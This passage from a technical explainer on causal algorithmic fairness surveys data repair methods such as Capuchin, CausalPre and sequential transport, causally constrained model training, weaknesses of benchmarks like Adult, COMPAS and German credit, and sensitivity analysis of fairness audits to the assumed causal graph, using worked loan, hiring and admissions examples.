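Salimi and colleagues treat discrimination as an error in a database. Users of their system, Capuchin, mark the *admissible* columns instead of supplying a graph. The protected attribute may legitimately influence the outcome through these columns, which are the resolving variables from the earlier section on judging paths. Capuchin then adds and deletes rows, changing the data as little as it can, until the outcome is unrelated to the *inadmissible* columns, including the protected attribute, among people with the same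 admissible values.

Among younger loan applicants with permanent jobs, the bank approved 108 of the 180 in the minority (60%) and 130 of the 200 in the majority (65%). If age and job status are admissible, one possible repair is to delete 14 of the rejected minority applications, which raises the minority's approval rate to 65%. Lowering the majority's rate to 60% by deleting approved applications would take 25 deletions, so the first repair is smaller.

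The size of the repair can measure unfairness. In *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy*, Vologdin, Tao and Gilad (2026) estimate how many rows would have to change to make a table fair, and add enough random noise to the result to protect the privacy of the people in the table. An auditor could then compare the unfairness of tables she isn't allowed to see.

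On the Adult dataset, the most flexible version of Capuchin removed almost half of the discrimination and lowered accuracy by only 1%. *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) reports that Capuchin's repairs reduced bias about as much as dropping the protected and inadmissible columns, while keeping accuracy much higher. The paper attributes the extra accuracy to the repairs only approximately meeting the independence condition. Some of that accuracy may therefore come from bias the repairs left behind.

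Adding and deleting rows can also distort the rest of the table. *CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) gives the example of an employer who hires men for manual work more often than women, regardless of strength. A repair that only has to make hiring depend on strength might produce a table in which every man is strong and every woman is weak.

Their own method, CausalPre, aims to keep all relationships between the other columns and change only how the outcome depends on them. It needs no graph, not even a list of the outcome's direct causes. The user sorts the columns into protected, inadmissible, admissible and "additional" ones, which have nothing to do with the protected attribute. CausalPre then produces a new table in two stages:

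1. It generates the columns other than the outcome so that they are related to one another as before. Large tables have too many combinations of values to count, so it divides the columns into small overlapping groups, puts strongly related columns together, and generates one group after another.
2. It draws each person's outcome using only the admissible and additional columns that predict it best.

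With enough data, a model trained on the repaired table would make nearly the same predictions as one trained on the original table with the protected and inadmissible columns removed. In the loan example, both models would leave a gap of 11.2 points, because the outcomes in stage 2 come from approval rates that mix the two groups. The main advantage of the repair is that the organisation can share a complete table, and people who train models on all of its columns won't bring the discrimination back.

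Zheng and colleagues repaired only the training data and tested the models on unmodified records. They measured discrimination by comparing the groups' odds of a positive prediction among people with the same admissible values. On Census-KDD, a table with 196,130 rows and 28 columns, their method, CausalPre, reduced discrimination by 59% to 77%, depending on the type of model, and the models' ranking scores fell by less than 0.7%. On Adult, the scores were on average 1.67% higher than with a version of Capuchin, and discrimination was similar or lower. On the smaller COMPAS data, the rival method OTClean did about as well as CausalPre overall.

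The difference in running time was much larger. CausalPre repaired Census-KDD in under two minutes, while one version of Capuchin had not finished after eight hours and OTClean ran out of memory. On artificial tables with 60 million rows, CausalPre handled 70 columns. The only other method that could handle this many rows, a faster version of Capuchin, ran out of memory at 20 columns.

CausalPre's reliability depends on how well the user sorts the columns. If the user files neighbourhood under "additional" and it reveals ethnicity, the new outcomes can depend on neighbourhood and so discriminate by ethnicity again. The auditor can check for this by testing whether the "additional" columns predict the protected attribute.

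### Moving one group's values onto the other's

The last method changes the minority's records until the two groups match, leaving the majority's records unchanged. Statisticians call this *transport*. For a numerical variable, it usually means matching ranks, so a minority applicant with her group's median income is assigned the majority's median income.

The order matters when the auditor adjusts several variables, so *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2024) adjusts causes before their effects. Suppose experience influences salary, and a minority applicant has 3 years of experience, which is more than 60% of minority applicants have. The same rank among majority applicants corresponds to 5 years, so the auditor changes her experience to 5 years. The auditor then finds her salary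 rank among minority applicants with 3 years of experience, and replaces her salary with the one at the same rank among majority applicants with 5 years.

Fernandes Machado and colleagues use this method to test individual cases and leave data repair for future work. Plečko and Bareinboim propose a repair that works the same way, moving the confounders first, then the mediators, and finally the outcome. If business necessity justifies a variable, the repair doesn't move that variable to the other group's pattern, but still adjusts it for any changes in its causes.

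In the loan example, suppose the auditor accepts the influence of permanent jobs but not of age. She first gives the minority the majority's ages. Older people have permanent jobs more often, so the minority's job rate rises from 34% to 36%, although its rate at each age stays the same. She then gives the minority the majority's approval rates for each combination of age and job status. The remaining gap of 8 points is the part that runs through jobs. If she accepted age but not jobs, 2.8 points would remain.

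It may seem simpler to move all the variables at once, by finding the smallest set of changes that makes the two groups' records match. Plečko and Bareinboim show with a small example that this can go wrong. A company tests 80 men and 80 women, and half of each group score high. It hires all the high-scoring men and half of the low-scoring ones. For women, it does the reverse:

| | Men | Women | Women after moving everything at once |
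|---|---|---|---|
| High score, hired | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| High score, rejected | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Low score, hired | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Low score, rejected | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The company hires 60 men and 60 women, so there is no overall gap. High and low scores are close together in this example, so changing a score counts as a smaller change than changing a hiring decision. The smallest repair therefore gives low scores to the 20 rejected women and high scores to 20 of the 40 low-scoring women who were hired. The women's records now match the men's exactly.

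But which scores the repair changed depended on who was hired. Women lost high scores because the company had rejected them, so the scores now contain information about the other influences on hiring. To measure the indirect effect, Plečko and Bareinboim apply the men's hiring rule to the women's new scores and keep those other influences as they were. The rule would hire 50 of the 80 women instead of 60. The repaired data therefore have an indirect effect of 12.5 points, although the original scores were the same in both groups.

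Moving the variables in causal order avoids this. The scores already match, so the auditor leaves them unchanged. The auditor then changes hiring decisions among people with the same score until all the high-scoring women and half of the low-scoring ones are hired.

The method's result depends on the direction of the arrows in the causal graph. In an example from Fernandes Machado and colleagues, a model gives a simulated person with two features a score of 18%. The person's score in the other group would be 61% if the first feature influences the second, and 56% if the second influences the first.

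Transport also changes the minority's features, so it has the same weakness as the method in the fourth row of the earlier table. If the bank trains a model on the moved records and then scores real applicants on their unmoved details, the gap is 10.8 points again. The model has learned the majority's approval rates, but real minority applicants are still younger and less likely to have permanent jobs. To avoid this, the bank would also have to move every new minority applicant's details.

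### How far to trust the benchmark results

Researchers test most of these methods on the same few data sets, and each has problems that affect what the results mean.

The Adult dataset comes from the 1994 US census, so it is of little use for understanding incomes today. About 70% of the people in Ghai and Mueller's sample are men, and most of the men are married while most of the women are single. Ghai and Mueller treat this as a sampling error and delete the arrow from gender to marital status, so part of the improvement they report comes from correcting for how the data were collected.

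Results on Adult are also hard to compare between papers. Ghai and Mueller used 3,000 rows, and Zheng and colleagues used 32,561. Van Breugel and colleagues describe a data set of over 65,000, although the full version of Adult has only 48,842. The methods relied on different graphs or different lists of acceptable columns. Because nobody knows the true graph, a test on Adult can show that a method removed the paths it was set to remove, but not that discrimination happened through those paths.

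COMPAS is small, with about 6,000 rows in the version that Zheng and colleagues used. Their results varied more from test to test on it than on the larger tables. White defendants in the data are older on average than Black defendants, which led the PC algorithm in Ghai and Mueller's tool to draw a false arrow between age and race. The recorded outcome also depends on whom the police arrest, so a fall in accuracy after a repair may not be a real loss.

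German credit, a table of 1,000 bank customers from the 1970s, has a more basic fault in that it doesn't show every customer's sex. Fernandes Machado and colleagues reproduce a causal graph for it that starts with sex. But the statistician Ulrike Grömping showed in 2019 that the usual key to the table's codes was wrong. One code covers both women who are or have been married and single men, so nobody can tell the sex of the customers who have it. Estimates of the effect of sex based on this table are therefore unreliable.

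A better test is to add a known bias to the data and see whether the repair removes it. Van Breugel and colleagues took a different set of credit records and changed some approvals for one ethnic group to rejections. They then trained models on the repaired data and compared their predictions with the original decisions. As the added bias grew, models trained on data from DECAF still predicted those decisions well, while models trained without the repair got worse. This is good evidence that DECAF can remove a simple direct bias, though real discrimination may be harder to isolate.

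The published running times are the easiest figures to rely on, because they don't depend on the true graph. To check whether a repair has worked in her own case, the auditor should set aside some recent, unrepaired applications with the protected attribute recorded. She can then run the trained model on them and split the gap in its predictions into direct, indirect and spurious parts.

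## Training a model under causal constraints

A bank can also leave its records as they are and constrain the model during training. Developers usually look for the most accurate model that gives both groups the same average prediction. Such a model may still have large direct, indirect and spurious effects that cancel out. Causal constraints limit each effect separately, but they require a causal graph and can make the model much less accurate.

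### Why closing the gap is not enough

In the loan example, 5 points of the majority's 15.8-point lead are a direct effect of ethnicity. Suppose the bank trains a linear model on ethnicity, age and job status, and requires the average prediction to be the same for both groups. The most accurate such model keeps the original weights for age and job status and shifts the two groups' scores towards each other until the averages match. A majority applicant now scores 10.8 points lower than a minority applicant of the same age and job status. The direct effect has reversed and more than doubled in size, while the other two effects are unchanged.

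Plečko and Bareinboim prove that something similar nearly always happens in linear models. In their *Fair Prediction Theorem*, they draw the strength of every arrow in the standard fairness model at random, between −1 and 1, and find the linear model that best predicts the outcome with a gap of zero. The probability that its direct, indirect and spurious effects are all zero is zero. This is because, as in the loan example, the best model only shifts the groups' scores, so it has no indirect or spurious effect only if the data had none, and random strengths practically never produce such data.

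The theorem also covers models whose effects are small but not zero. For any number of confounders and mediators, some tolerance is small enough that at most a quarter of the random cases fall within it. This adds little, because such a tolerance must exist once the exact case has zero probability, and the theorem doesn't give its size. Real graphs also have missing arrows, which a random draw never produces. If ethnicity were unrelated to both age and jobs, the whole gap would be direct, and closing it would remove every effect.

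Plečko and Bareinboim also tested three common methods on the COMPAS data:

- *Reweighing* gives the training records weights that make race and the recorded outcome unrelated, and then trains an ordinary model.
- *Reductions* limits the gap while the model is learning.
- *Reject-option classification* trains an ordinary model and then gives each group its own cut-off, as close to 50% as possible, so that the gap disappears.

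All three shrank the gap substantially compared with an unconstrained model, but none removed all the effects along the paths. Some of the remaining effects may be acceptable, since a court that accepts the influence of past offences would not want to remove the indirect effect. Separate cut-offs are harder to defend, because defendants of different races can get different labels even when they have the same age and record.

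### Leaving out what the attribute influences

The simplest causal constraint is to use only variables that the protected attribute does not influence. Kusner and colleagues proved that a model built this way is counterfactually fair. A model can also use a variable that the attribute influences and cancel out the attribute's contribution, as the second model for Bob did, but the developer then needs the equations as well as the graph.

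In the loan example, only age would remain. A linear model based on age leaves a gap of 3.3 points, all of it spurious, and explains 3% of the variation in the bank's past approvals, compared with 19% for the unconstrained model.

Zuo and colleagues extended the rule to graphs in which some lines have no direction. They sort the variables into those the attribute definitely influences, those it definitely doesn't, and those it influences in only some of the possible graphs. Their cautious model uses only the variables that the attribute definitely doesn't influence, and their relaxed model adds the uncertain ones.

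They tested both on data from 100 random graphs of each size. In the table, unfairness is the average change in a prediction when the attribute changes, and error is the typical distance between a prediction and the outcome.

| Variables used | Unfairness, 10 variables | Error, 10 variables | Unfairness, 40 variables | Error, 40 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.288 | 0.621 | 0.095 | 0.600 |
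| All except the attribute | 0.200 | 0.637 | 0.075 | 0.601 |
| Relaxed model | 0.023 | 1.031 | 0.009 | 0.755 |
| Cautious model | 0 | 1.137 | 0 | 0.800 |

The cautious model's error was 83% higher than the unconstrained model's with 10 variables and 33% higher with 40. Most of this increase came from the rule itself rather than the missing edge directions, since the errors with the full graph would still have been 1.065 and 0.766.

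The rule reduced accuracy much less on the records of 395 secondary school pupils. According to the learned graph, sex influenced study time, going out, and drinking on workdays and at weekends. Leaving out these four columns and sex raised the average error in predicted grades only from 3.49 to 3.51. The effect of changing a pupil's sex fell from 0.76 to zero, but Zuo and colleagues measured it using the same learned graph, so the measurement would not have revealed an error in the graph.

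### Adding the effects to the training problem

Plečko and Bareinboim propose replacing the constraint on the gap with constraints on its parts. Let *f*(*x*, *z*, *w*) be the model's prediction for someone in group *x* with confounders *z* and mediators *w*. The developer solves the following problem:

minimise the average of [*Y* − *f*(*X*, *Z*, *W*)]²

subject to

direct: Σ [*f*(*x*₁, *z*, *w*) − *f*(*x*₀, *z*, *w*)] × P(*w* | *x*₀, *z*) × P(*z* | *x*₀) = 0

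indirect: Σ *f*(*x*₁, *z*, *w*) × [P(*w* | *x*₁, *z*) − P(*w* | *x*₀, *z*)] × P(*z* | *x*₀) = 0

spurious: Σ *f*(*x*₁, *z*, *w*) × P(*w* | *x*₁, *z*) × [P(*z* | *x*₁) − P(*z* | *x*₀)] = 0

These are the formulas from the section on measuring paths, with the model's prediction in place of the outcome. The full version adds two constraints, which repeat the direct formula with the other group's mediators and the indirect formula with the other group's predictions, so that the result does not depend on the order of the steps. A developer who accepts one of the effects as a business necessity leaves out the constraints on that effect.

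Plečko and Bareinboim note that the method's guarantee still holds if unrecorded factors affect the real outcome along with the attribute, the confounders or the mediators. The prediction depends only on the recorded inputs, so these factors can affect it only through those inputs. Unrecorded factors that affect both the attribute and the mediators remain a problem.

The table shows what different constraints do to a linear model in the loan example. The effects and the gap are in percentage points.

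| Constraint | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Gap | Variation in past approvals explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 15.8 | 19% |
| No gap | −10.8 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 0 | 17% |
| No direct effect | 0 | 8.2 | 3.0 | 11.2 | 19% |
| No direct or spurious effect | 0 | 8.3 | 0 | 8.3 | 17% |
| No effects at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Forbidding only the direct effect gives the same model as deleting the ethnicity column, so the gap is again 11.2 points.

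If the spurious effect is also forbidden, the model has to deduct about 4 points from everyone over 40 to cancel the advantage older applicants get from having permanent jobs more often. The bank would then have removed an ethnic disparity by treating older applicants worse than younger ones with the same job status, which may be age discrimination.

If the bank forbids all three effects, the linear model has no variables left to use and gives everyone a 45.5% chance. With more variables it could do better, for example by balancing a mediator that favours the majority against one that favours the minority. The constraints permit such cancellation because they apply to averages.

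A lower figure in the last column is not always a real loss, because the bank's past decisions may have been biased.

### Training with a partly known graph

The constraints above require the developer to know which variables are confounders and which are mediators. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* relaxes this requirement. Its criterion, *interventional fairness*, requires the model's predictions to have the same distribution whether everyone belonged to one group or everyone belonged to the other, with the accepted variables held fixed. The criterion compares whole groups, so the developer does not need an equation for each person's counterfactual.

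The method gives the model access to every variable but adds a penalty for unfairness:

average prediction error + *λ* × difference between the two interventions

The developer chooses *λ*, the weight of the fairness penalty. At zero, the penalty has no effect, and higher values reduce the difference but lower accuracy. Unlike a strict constraint, a penalty usually leaves some unfairness.

The method still needs a partly directed graph of all the variables. With many variables, a discovery algorithm has to run a large number of independence tests, and its mistakes accumulate. Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, reduces the number of tests by drawing arrows only between clusters of variables. The method works as follows:

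1. The user sorts the variables into clusters, such as medical results, physical test scores and education.
2. An algorithm tests for independence between whole clusters and draws a partly directed graph of them. The arrows inside each cluster remain unknown.
3. The method lists the sets of clusters that the developer might have to adjust for as confounders. At least one of these sets is right for the true graph.
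4. During training, the method calculates the unfairness with each set and penalises the largest result.

In the supermarket example, the line between religion and home region might have no direction. If region influences religion, the developer must adjust for region, but if religion influences region, she must not. The method calculates the unfairness with and without this adjustment and reduces whichever figure is higher. When the cluster graph is too coarse to show which adjustments would work, the method splits some of the clusters and tries again.

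Chikahara tested it on Adult, German credit and OULAD, a data set of university students. As in the DECAF tests, a higher ranking score means better predictions. Unfairness is a distance between the predictions under different interventions, so zero means the predictions are identical. The figures are averages over 20 runs.

| Model | Adult: ranking | Adult: unfairness | German: ranking | German: unfairness | OULAD: ranking | OULAD: unfairness |
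|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.874 | 0.030 | 0.762 | 0.173 | 0.697 | 0.061 |
| Without the protected attributes | 0.805 | 0.018 | 0.695 | 0.101 | 0.654 | 0.004 |
| Earlier penalty method | 0.812 | 0.015 | 0.756 | 0.082 | 0.641 | 0.005 |
| Cluster method | 0.829 | 0.014 | 0.760 | 0.065 | 0.660 | 0.001 |
| Only uninfluenced variables, full graph | 0.709 | 0 | 0.582 | 0 | 0.628 | 0 |

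The cluster method was more accurate than the earlier penalty method on all three data sets and at least as fair. On Adult, it was fairer by only 0.001, much less than the variation between runs, and it left almost half of the original unfairness. On German credit, it left over a third. Using only variables that the sensitive attribute doesn't influence would have removed the rest but lowered accuracy much further. Chikahara measured unfairness with causal graphs from earlier papers, and those graphs may be wrong.

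Artificial data give a better test because the true graph is known. With 15 variables, unfairness was 0.060 for the cluster method and 0.069 for the earlier method. With 45 variables, it was 0.020 for the cluster method and 0.040 for the earlier one, and their prediction errors were almost the same. This fits the idea that clusters help most when a full graph is hard to learn, although the results varied widely between data sets.

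The method assumes no hidden common causes and no loops in the arrows between clusters. A user could easily create a loop by putting early schooling and adult training in one cluster and first job in another. In further tests, the method still improved fairness when the clusters formed loops, but its guarantee no longer applied.

### What causal criteria can cost

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* argues that causal constraints can sacrifice much more than accuracy. It considers a college with a limited number of places, whose stakeholders all care about how many students graduate and how many come from an under-represented group, but differ in how much weight they give to diversity. The paper proves that for policies meeting several causal criteria, including counterfactual fairness, there is almost always another policy the college could adopt that every stakeholder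 would prefer.

Counterfactual fairness can even force the college to hold a lottery. Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for 100 places, and that the college sees only their group and whether their test score is high or low. Suppose also that anyone might have had either score if they had belonged to the other group. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Take the applicants with the best chance of admission, say those in group A with high scores.
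2. To be fair, the college must give them the same chance, on average, as they would have had in group B, where some would have had high scores and others low ones.
3. Nobody in group B has a better chance than they do, so the average can match theirs only if everyone in group B has that same chance.
4. The same reasoning from group B back to group A shows that everyone has an equal chance, which is 50%.

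Now suppose that 50 applicants in group A and 30 in group B have high scores, and that 90% of high scorers and 50% of low scorers would graduate. The lottery admits 50 people from each group, and 66 of the 100 students graduate. The college could instead admit 45 high scorers from group A, along with 30 high scorers and 25 low scorers from group B. Then 80 students would graduate, and 55 of the 100 admitted would come from group B. Anyone who values graduation and does not object to diversity would prefer this policy.

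Accepting some causal paths may still require a lottery. In the paper's main example, the college objects only to race's influence on test scores through unequal educational opportunities, but it still has to admit everyone with the same probability. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and age had no causal connection with race, it could select by age but not by test score. The age-only model in the loan example has the same problem.

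The lottery result has exceptions. If belonging to the other group would change everyone's score by the same number of points, the college can set two cut-offs that far apart and meet the criterion. According to the paper, this is unlikely because race probably affects different people's scores in different ways. The lottery argument also fails if the criterion compares broader sets of applicants instead of those with identical records, though such policies are typically still worse for every stakeholder.

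The general theorem assumes that stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group. As in the Fair Prediction Theorem, "almost always" means that exceptions have zero probability if the data come from a random draw. The theorem does not show that the loss is large. The paper also identifies a weaker criterion, *counterfactual predictive parity*, that a college can sometimes meet without this loss. It requires that, among rejected applicants, the same share of each group would have graduated if admitted.

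The result depends on judging policies only by their outcomes. Someone who thinks no applicant should lose a place because of race, even if this meant more students would graduate, could reasonably keep the constraint. The policies with better outcomes set a separate cut-off for each racial group, which American colleges can hardly do since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

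The paper proves the same result for ordinary equalized odds, so the result is not a reason to prefer statistical criteria either. It recommends choosing the policy with the best expected outcomes and including diversity among the goals. The college still needs causal reasoning to estimate who would graduate if admitted, and the stakeholders must decide how much to value diversity. An auditor can also measure the effect along every path without requiring the college to set any of the effects to zero.

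### How reliably common practices help

Many developers use simpler practices, such as dropping the protected attribute or giving each group its own cut-off. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, tested whether these still help when the data change slightly. They learned partly directed graphs from six data sets, filled in the missing directions in different ways, and fitted equations to each completed graph. They then generated new data from pairs of these graphs and searched for pairs on which the same practice had different effects. They measured unfairness as the difference between groups in the share of people with a good true outcome who received a favourable prediction.

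On the original data, dropping the protected attribute reduced this difference by 0.02 to 0.09 in five of the six data sets and increased it by 0.05 in the heart disease records. Results on the generated data were more mixed. For Adult, the paper's text reports a reduction of 0.13 under one graph and an increase of 0.09 under another, but the main table does not contain that pair of figures. The table shows changes of 0.06 in each direction for decision trees on Adult, and no increase on any data set for logistic regression. The evidence that dropping the attribute can increase the difference is therefore weaker than the text suggests.

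Two methods that adjust a model's predictions after training were less reliable. *Threshold Optimizer*, which gives each group its own cut-off, was robust in 5 of 15 combinations of data set and model type, and *Calibrated Equalized Odds* in 2. With logistic regression on Adult, Threshold Optimizer increased the difference by 0.27 in one generated data set and reduced it by 0.10 in another. A method could also be robust without helping. Threshold Optimizer changed the difference by at most 0.03 in either direction in the four combinations that Monjezi and colleagues name as robust for it.

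The directions of the arrows probably explain less of the contradictions than the paper implies. Graphs in the same equivalence class can reproduce the same data, and a practice would have the same measured effect on that data whichever way the arrows pointed. The contradictions must therefore come from differences in the generated data, which depend on the fitted equations and their strengths. Some of the contradictory pairs had identical graphs. The study is better evidence that these practices are sensitive to modest changes in the data than that arrow directions matter, though the search looked for the worst cases. Developers can run the same search on their own data before they rely on a practice. Fitting the equations took about four hours per data set, and finding a contradictory pair took about five minutes.

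## Checking how far the verdict depends on the graph

The causal graph determines which part of a gap counts as direct, indirect or spurious, so a wrong graph can produce a wrong verdict even if every calculation is correct. An auditor usually can't prove that her graph is right, because very different graphs can produce the same records. But she can test how much her verdict would change with other plausible graphs, hidden common causes or errors in the data.

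### Two worlds with identical records

Suppose a company tests its job applicants and records each applicant's group, test score and hiring decision. Let *x* be 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority. The score *w* is 1 (a pass) with probability 0.3 + 0.4*x*, so 30% of the minority and 70% of the majority pass. In each group, the best-prepared applicants are the ones who pass, but the company does not record preparation. There are two ways the manager might decide:

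- **World 1:** He hires everyone who passes and nobody else.
- **World 2:** He never sees the scores. He judges preparation himself, and hires the best-prepared 30% of the minority and the best-prepared 70% of the majority.

In both worlds, everyone who passes gets a job and everyone who fails does not. The records are identical, with a hiring gap of 40 percentage points. In world 1 the whole gap is indirect because it runs through the score, so the company could close it by replacing the test. In world 2 the whole gap is direct because the manager holds the majority to a lower standard, so a new test would not change it.

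The formulas from the section on measuring paths give a direct effect of zero in both worlds, because they compare people with the same score. They fail in world 2 because preparation is a hidden common cause of the score and the decision.

Even recording preparation would not help here, because applicants in the same group with the same preparation always have the same score. The auditor therefore never sees what happens when only the score changes. She would need an experiment in which she altered some scores at random before the manager saw the files. His decisions would follow the altered scores in world 1 but not in world 2.

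### Kruskal's objection to the Berkeley analysis

William Kruskal raised this problem in a letter to Peter Bickel after the 1975 article on Berkeley's admissions. *Mediation*, a chapter of *The Book of Why* (2018) by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, describes their exchange. Kruskal doubted that any study of past records, as opposed to an experiment with fake applications, could clear the university. He pointed out that an unrecorded factor, such as an applicant's home state, might influence both department choice and admission.

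To show what could go wrong, he invented a university whose two departments admit all men from within the state and all women from outside it, and reject everyone else. The resulting numbers matched an example of Bickel's in which nobody seemed to discriminate. The table shows how the same rule could work in one department, with different numbers:

| | From within the state | From outside the state | Admission rate |
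|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40 applied, 40 admitted | 60 applied, 0 admitted | 40% |
| Women | 180 applied, 0 admitted | 120 applied, 120 admitted | 40% |

The admission rates are equal, but every applicant would have had the opposite result if they had been the other sex. The department also favours men on average. It would admit 220 of the 400 applicants if it treated them all as it treats men, and 180 if it treated them all as it treats women.

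Comparing men and women within a department hides this because department choice is a collider, influenced by both sex and home state. Even if men and women come from the same states overall, those who choose a particular department may not. Here, 40% of the men and 60% of the women are from within the state.

Bickel replied that departments differ from home states because departments make the decisions, while home state is only a criterion they might use. This is a good reason to examine each department separately, but it does not show that the men and women who apply to a department are otherwise alike. Kruskal's admission rule is far-fetched, but milder hidden causes are plausible. Bhadane and colleagues suggest technical skills, which could affect both where people apply and whether they get in.

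### Repeating the audit with many graphs

If the auditor is unsure about particular arrows, she can repeat the calculation with every graph that she considers plausible. Valério and colleagues automate this for the test of individual cases:

1. The auditor lists what she knows, such as which variables come first and which arrows are impossible.
2. The software draws many bootstrap samples from the training records and runs a causal discovery algorithm on each. If a result leaves some arrows undirected, the software lists every graph that fits it.
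3. It measures how much the graphs disagree. An arrow that appears in all of them or none scores 0, one that appears in half scores 1, and one that appears in 90% scores 0.47. The average over all arrows is the graph uncertainty.
4. It fits equations to each graph, calculates everyone's counterfactual, and works out the switch rates.
5. It reports the average switch rate and the range that covers 95% of the results.

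They first tried this on 1,000 artificial records with a protected attribute and two other features. The table shows the positive switch rate for a logistic regression model, meaning the share of people with a negative prediction who would have received a positive one if they had been in the other group.

| What the auditor rules out | Graph uncertainty | Average switch rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
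| Nothing | 0.77 | 20.5% | 0–60% |
| Any arrow into the attribute | 0.37 | 57.9% | 50–67% |
| The arrow from the attribute to the first feature | 0.54 | 0.4% | 0–7% |
| The arrow from the attribute to the second feature | 0.83 | 18.4% | 0–59% |

Without any restrictions, the range is too wide to be useful. Once the auditor specifies that nothing influences the attribute, the model is clearly unfair. If she instead rules out the arrow from the attribute to the first feature, the model looks fair, and the narrow range makes this result look reliable. But the algorithm could probably still draw that arrow in reverse, from the feature to the attribute, in which case changing the attribute would leave the feature unchanged. A narrow range therefore shows only that the graphs give similar results under the auditor's restrictions, so she has to defend each restriction.

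On the COMPAS data, Valério and colleagues specified that race, age and sex come before criminal history and the current charge, and do not influence one another. This reduced the overall graph uncertainty from 0.59 to 0.26. Among race and the variables it influences, however, the uncertainty rose from 0.26 to 0.33. The ranges for the switch rates still became narrower. For white defendants whom the models predicted would not reoffend, the share whose prediction would change if they were Black was:

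- 24.5–29.1% for logistic regression
- 28.8% for gradient boosting (the model mentioned earlier), with no visible variation between graphs
- 41.7–42.3% for a random forest

On Adult, a similar restriction increased the graph uncertainty from 0.50 to 0.67 overall, and from 0.65 to 0.76 among sex and the variables it influences. Yet the evidence of discrimination against women, which was weak and uncertain without the restriction, became firmer. More of the men with a high predicted income would have lost that prediction if they had been women, and the range was narrower.

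Valério and colleagues explain that the restriction rules out nonsensical arrows that the algorithm had drawn with high confidence. The remaining graphs differ more in their details, but they probably all still show sex influencing some of the model's inputs, which may be enough to support the verdict. The auditor should therefore check how much the verdict varies across the graphs, since some of their differences may not affect it.

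The ranges leave out several kinds of uncertainty. Valério and colleagues used one discovery algorithm and linear equations, and assumed there were no hidden common causes. Resampling can't reveal a hidden cause like the one in world 2, because samples from the two worlds look the same. The auditor could at least repeat the procedure with other discovery algorithms, since different algorithms often disagree.

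### Giving a range instead of a single number

When hidden causes make an effect impossible to calculate exactly, the auditor can calculate the lowest and highest values that fit the data. Researchers call this *partial identification*.

Take Berkeley's Department A, which admitted 62% of its male applicants and 82% of its female ones. The auditor wants to know how much being a woman would change the chance of admission if everyone applied there. Suppose an unrecorded factor may influence both department choice and admission, but nothing hidden influences both sex and either of them. Bhadane and colleagues give these limits for the effect:

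lowest = P(applied to A and admitted | woman) + P(applied to A and rejected | man) − 1

highest = 1 − P(applied to A and rejected | woman) − P(applied to A and admitted | man)

Among all applicants to the six largest departments, 4.8% of the women applied to Department A and were admitted, and 1.1% applied and were rejected. For men, the figures are 19.0% and 11.7%. The effect could therefore be anything from −84 to +80 percentage points. The range is so wide because 94% of the women and 69% of the men applied elsewhere, and the records don't show how Department A would have treated them. The 20-point lead for women is a reliable estimate of the effect only if the people who applied elsewhere resemble those who applied to Department A.

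Rho and colleagues developed a general method for finding such ranges, which also allows for several possible graphs:

1. Run the FCI algorithm, which allows for hidden common causes, and discard any graph that contradicts what is known about the variables.
2. For each remaining graph, generate thousands of complete causal models that fit the data, with different hidden factors and equations.
3. Calculate the effect in each model, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

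Hidden factors could take infinitely many forms, but only a limited number of cases matter if the recorded columns have a limited number of values. For example, if hidden causes link four yes-or-no columns, each hidden cause needs at most 17 values. Sixteen (2⁴) are enough to reproduce any pattern in the data, and adding one more reproduces the effect too. In a test on 50,000 artificial records, the ranges consistently contained the true effects.

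Rho and colleagues then applied the method to COMPAS scores, which run from 1 to 10, and measured effects on the chance of a score above 5. For race, they found a spurious effect of 23.5 to 27.7 percentage points against African-American defendants, and direct and indirect effects of exactly zero. Most of this precision comes from the graph. It has no path from race to the score, either direct or through past offences, so the whole gap of 25.4 points has to be spurious. The range for race reflects only uncertainty about the size of the gap.

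In this graph, changing a defendant's race would not change the score, so COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race. The models that Valério and colleagues trained on the same records were clearly unfair. The models differ, but the contrast probably comes mainly from the graphs. Valério and colleagues allowed race to influence a defendant's criminal record, while Rho and colleagues did not. Readers of either study should first ask whether the arrow from race to criminal record belongs in the graph. Rho and colleagues still consider the spurious effect unfair, because an algorithm could infer something like a defendant's zip code and use it against African-American defendants.

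The ranges are wider where their graph allows more paths. The direct effect of being over 30 is between −23.5 and +0.1 points. Rho and colleagues call this effect negative, which is likely but not certain because the range includes zero. For men compared with women, the indirect effect is between −5.8 and +17.4 points, so it could favour either sex.

The middle 95% is also not a guarantee. Many of the models fit the data equally well, so the range depends partly on how often the method generates each kind of model. Rho and colleagues suggest that an auditor who wants the worst case report the lowest and highest values the method finds.

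### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

A range that allows for any hidden cause is often too wide to be useful. In a *sensitivity analysis*, the auditor instead asks how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the verdict, and whether a cause that strong is plausible. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on whether smoking causes lung cancer.

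In the loan example, the bank approves majority applicants 5 percentage points more often than minority applicants of the same age and job status. Suppose loan officers also considered savings, which the bank did not record. If having savings raises the chance of approval by 25 points, and savings are 20 points more common among majority applicants of the same age and job status, then savings account for the whole gap (0.25 × 20 = 5 points) and the direct effect is zero. If having savings raises the chance of approval by 50 points, a 10-point difference in how common savings are would also explain the gap.

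A hidden factor is easier to judge when compared with a recorded one, such as permanent jobs, which account for 8 points of the gap. The direct effect is smaller than that, so a hidden factor could explain it away even if it mattered less than jobs do. Savings could plausibly matter that much, so the auditor should try to get data on them before accusing the bank of unequal treatment. If the direct effect were 20 points, savings would have to matter much more than jobs do to explain it away, and the accusation would be easier to defend.

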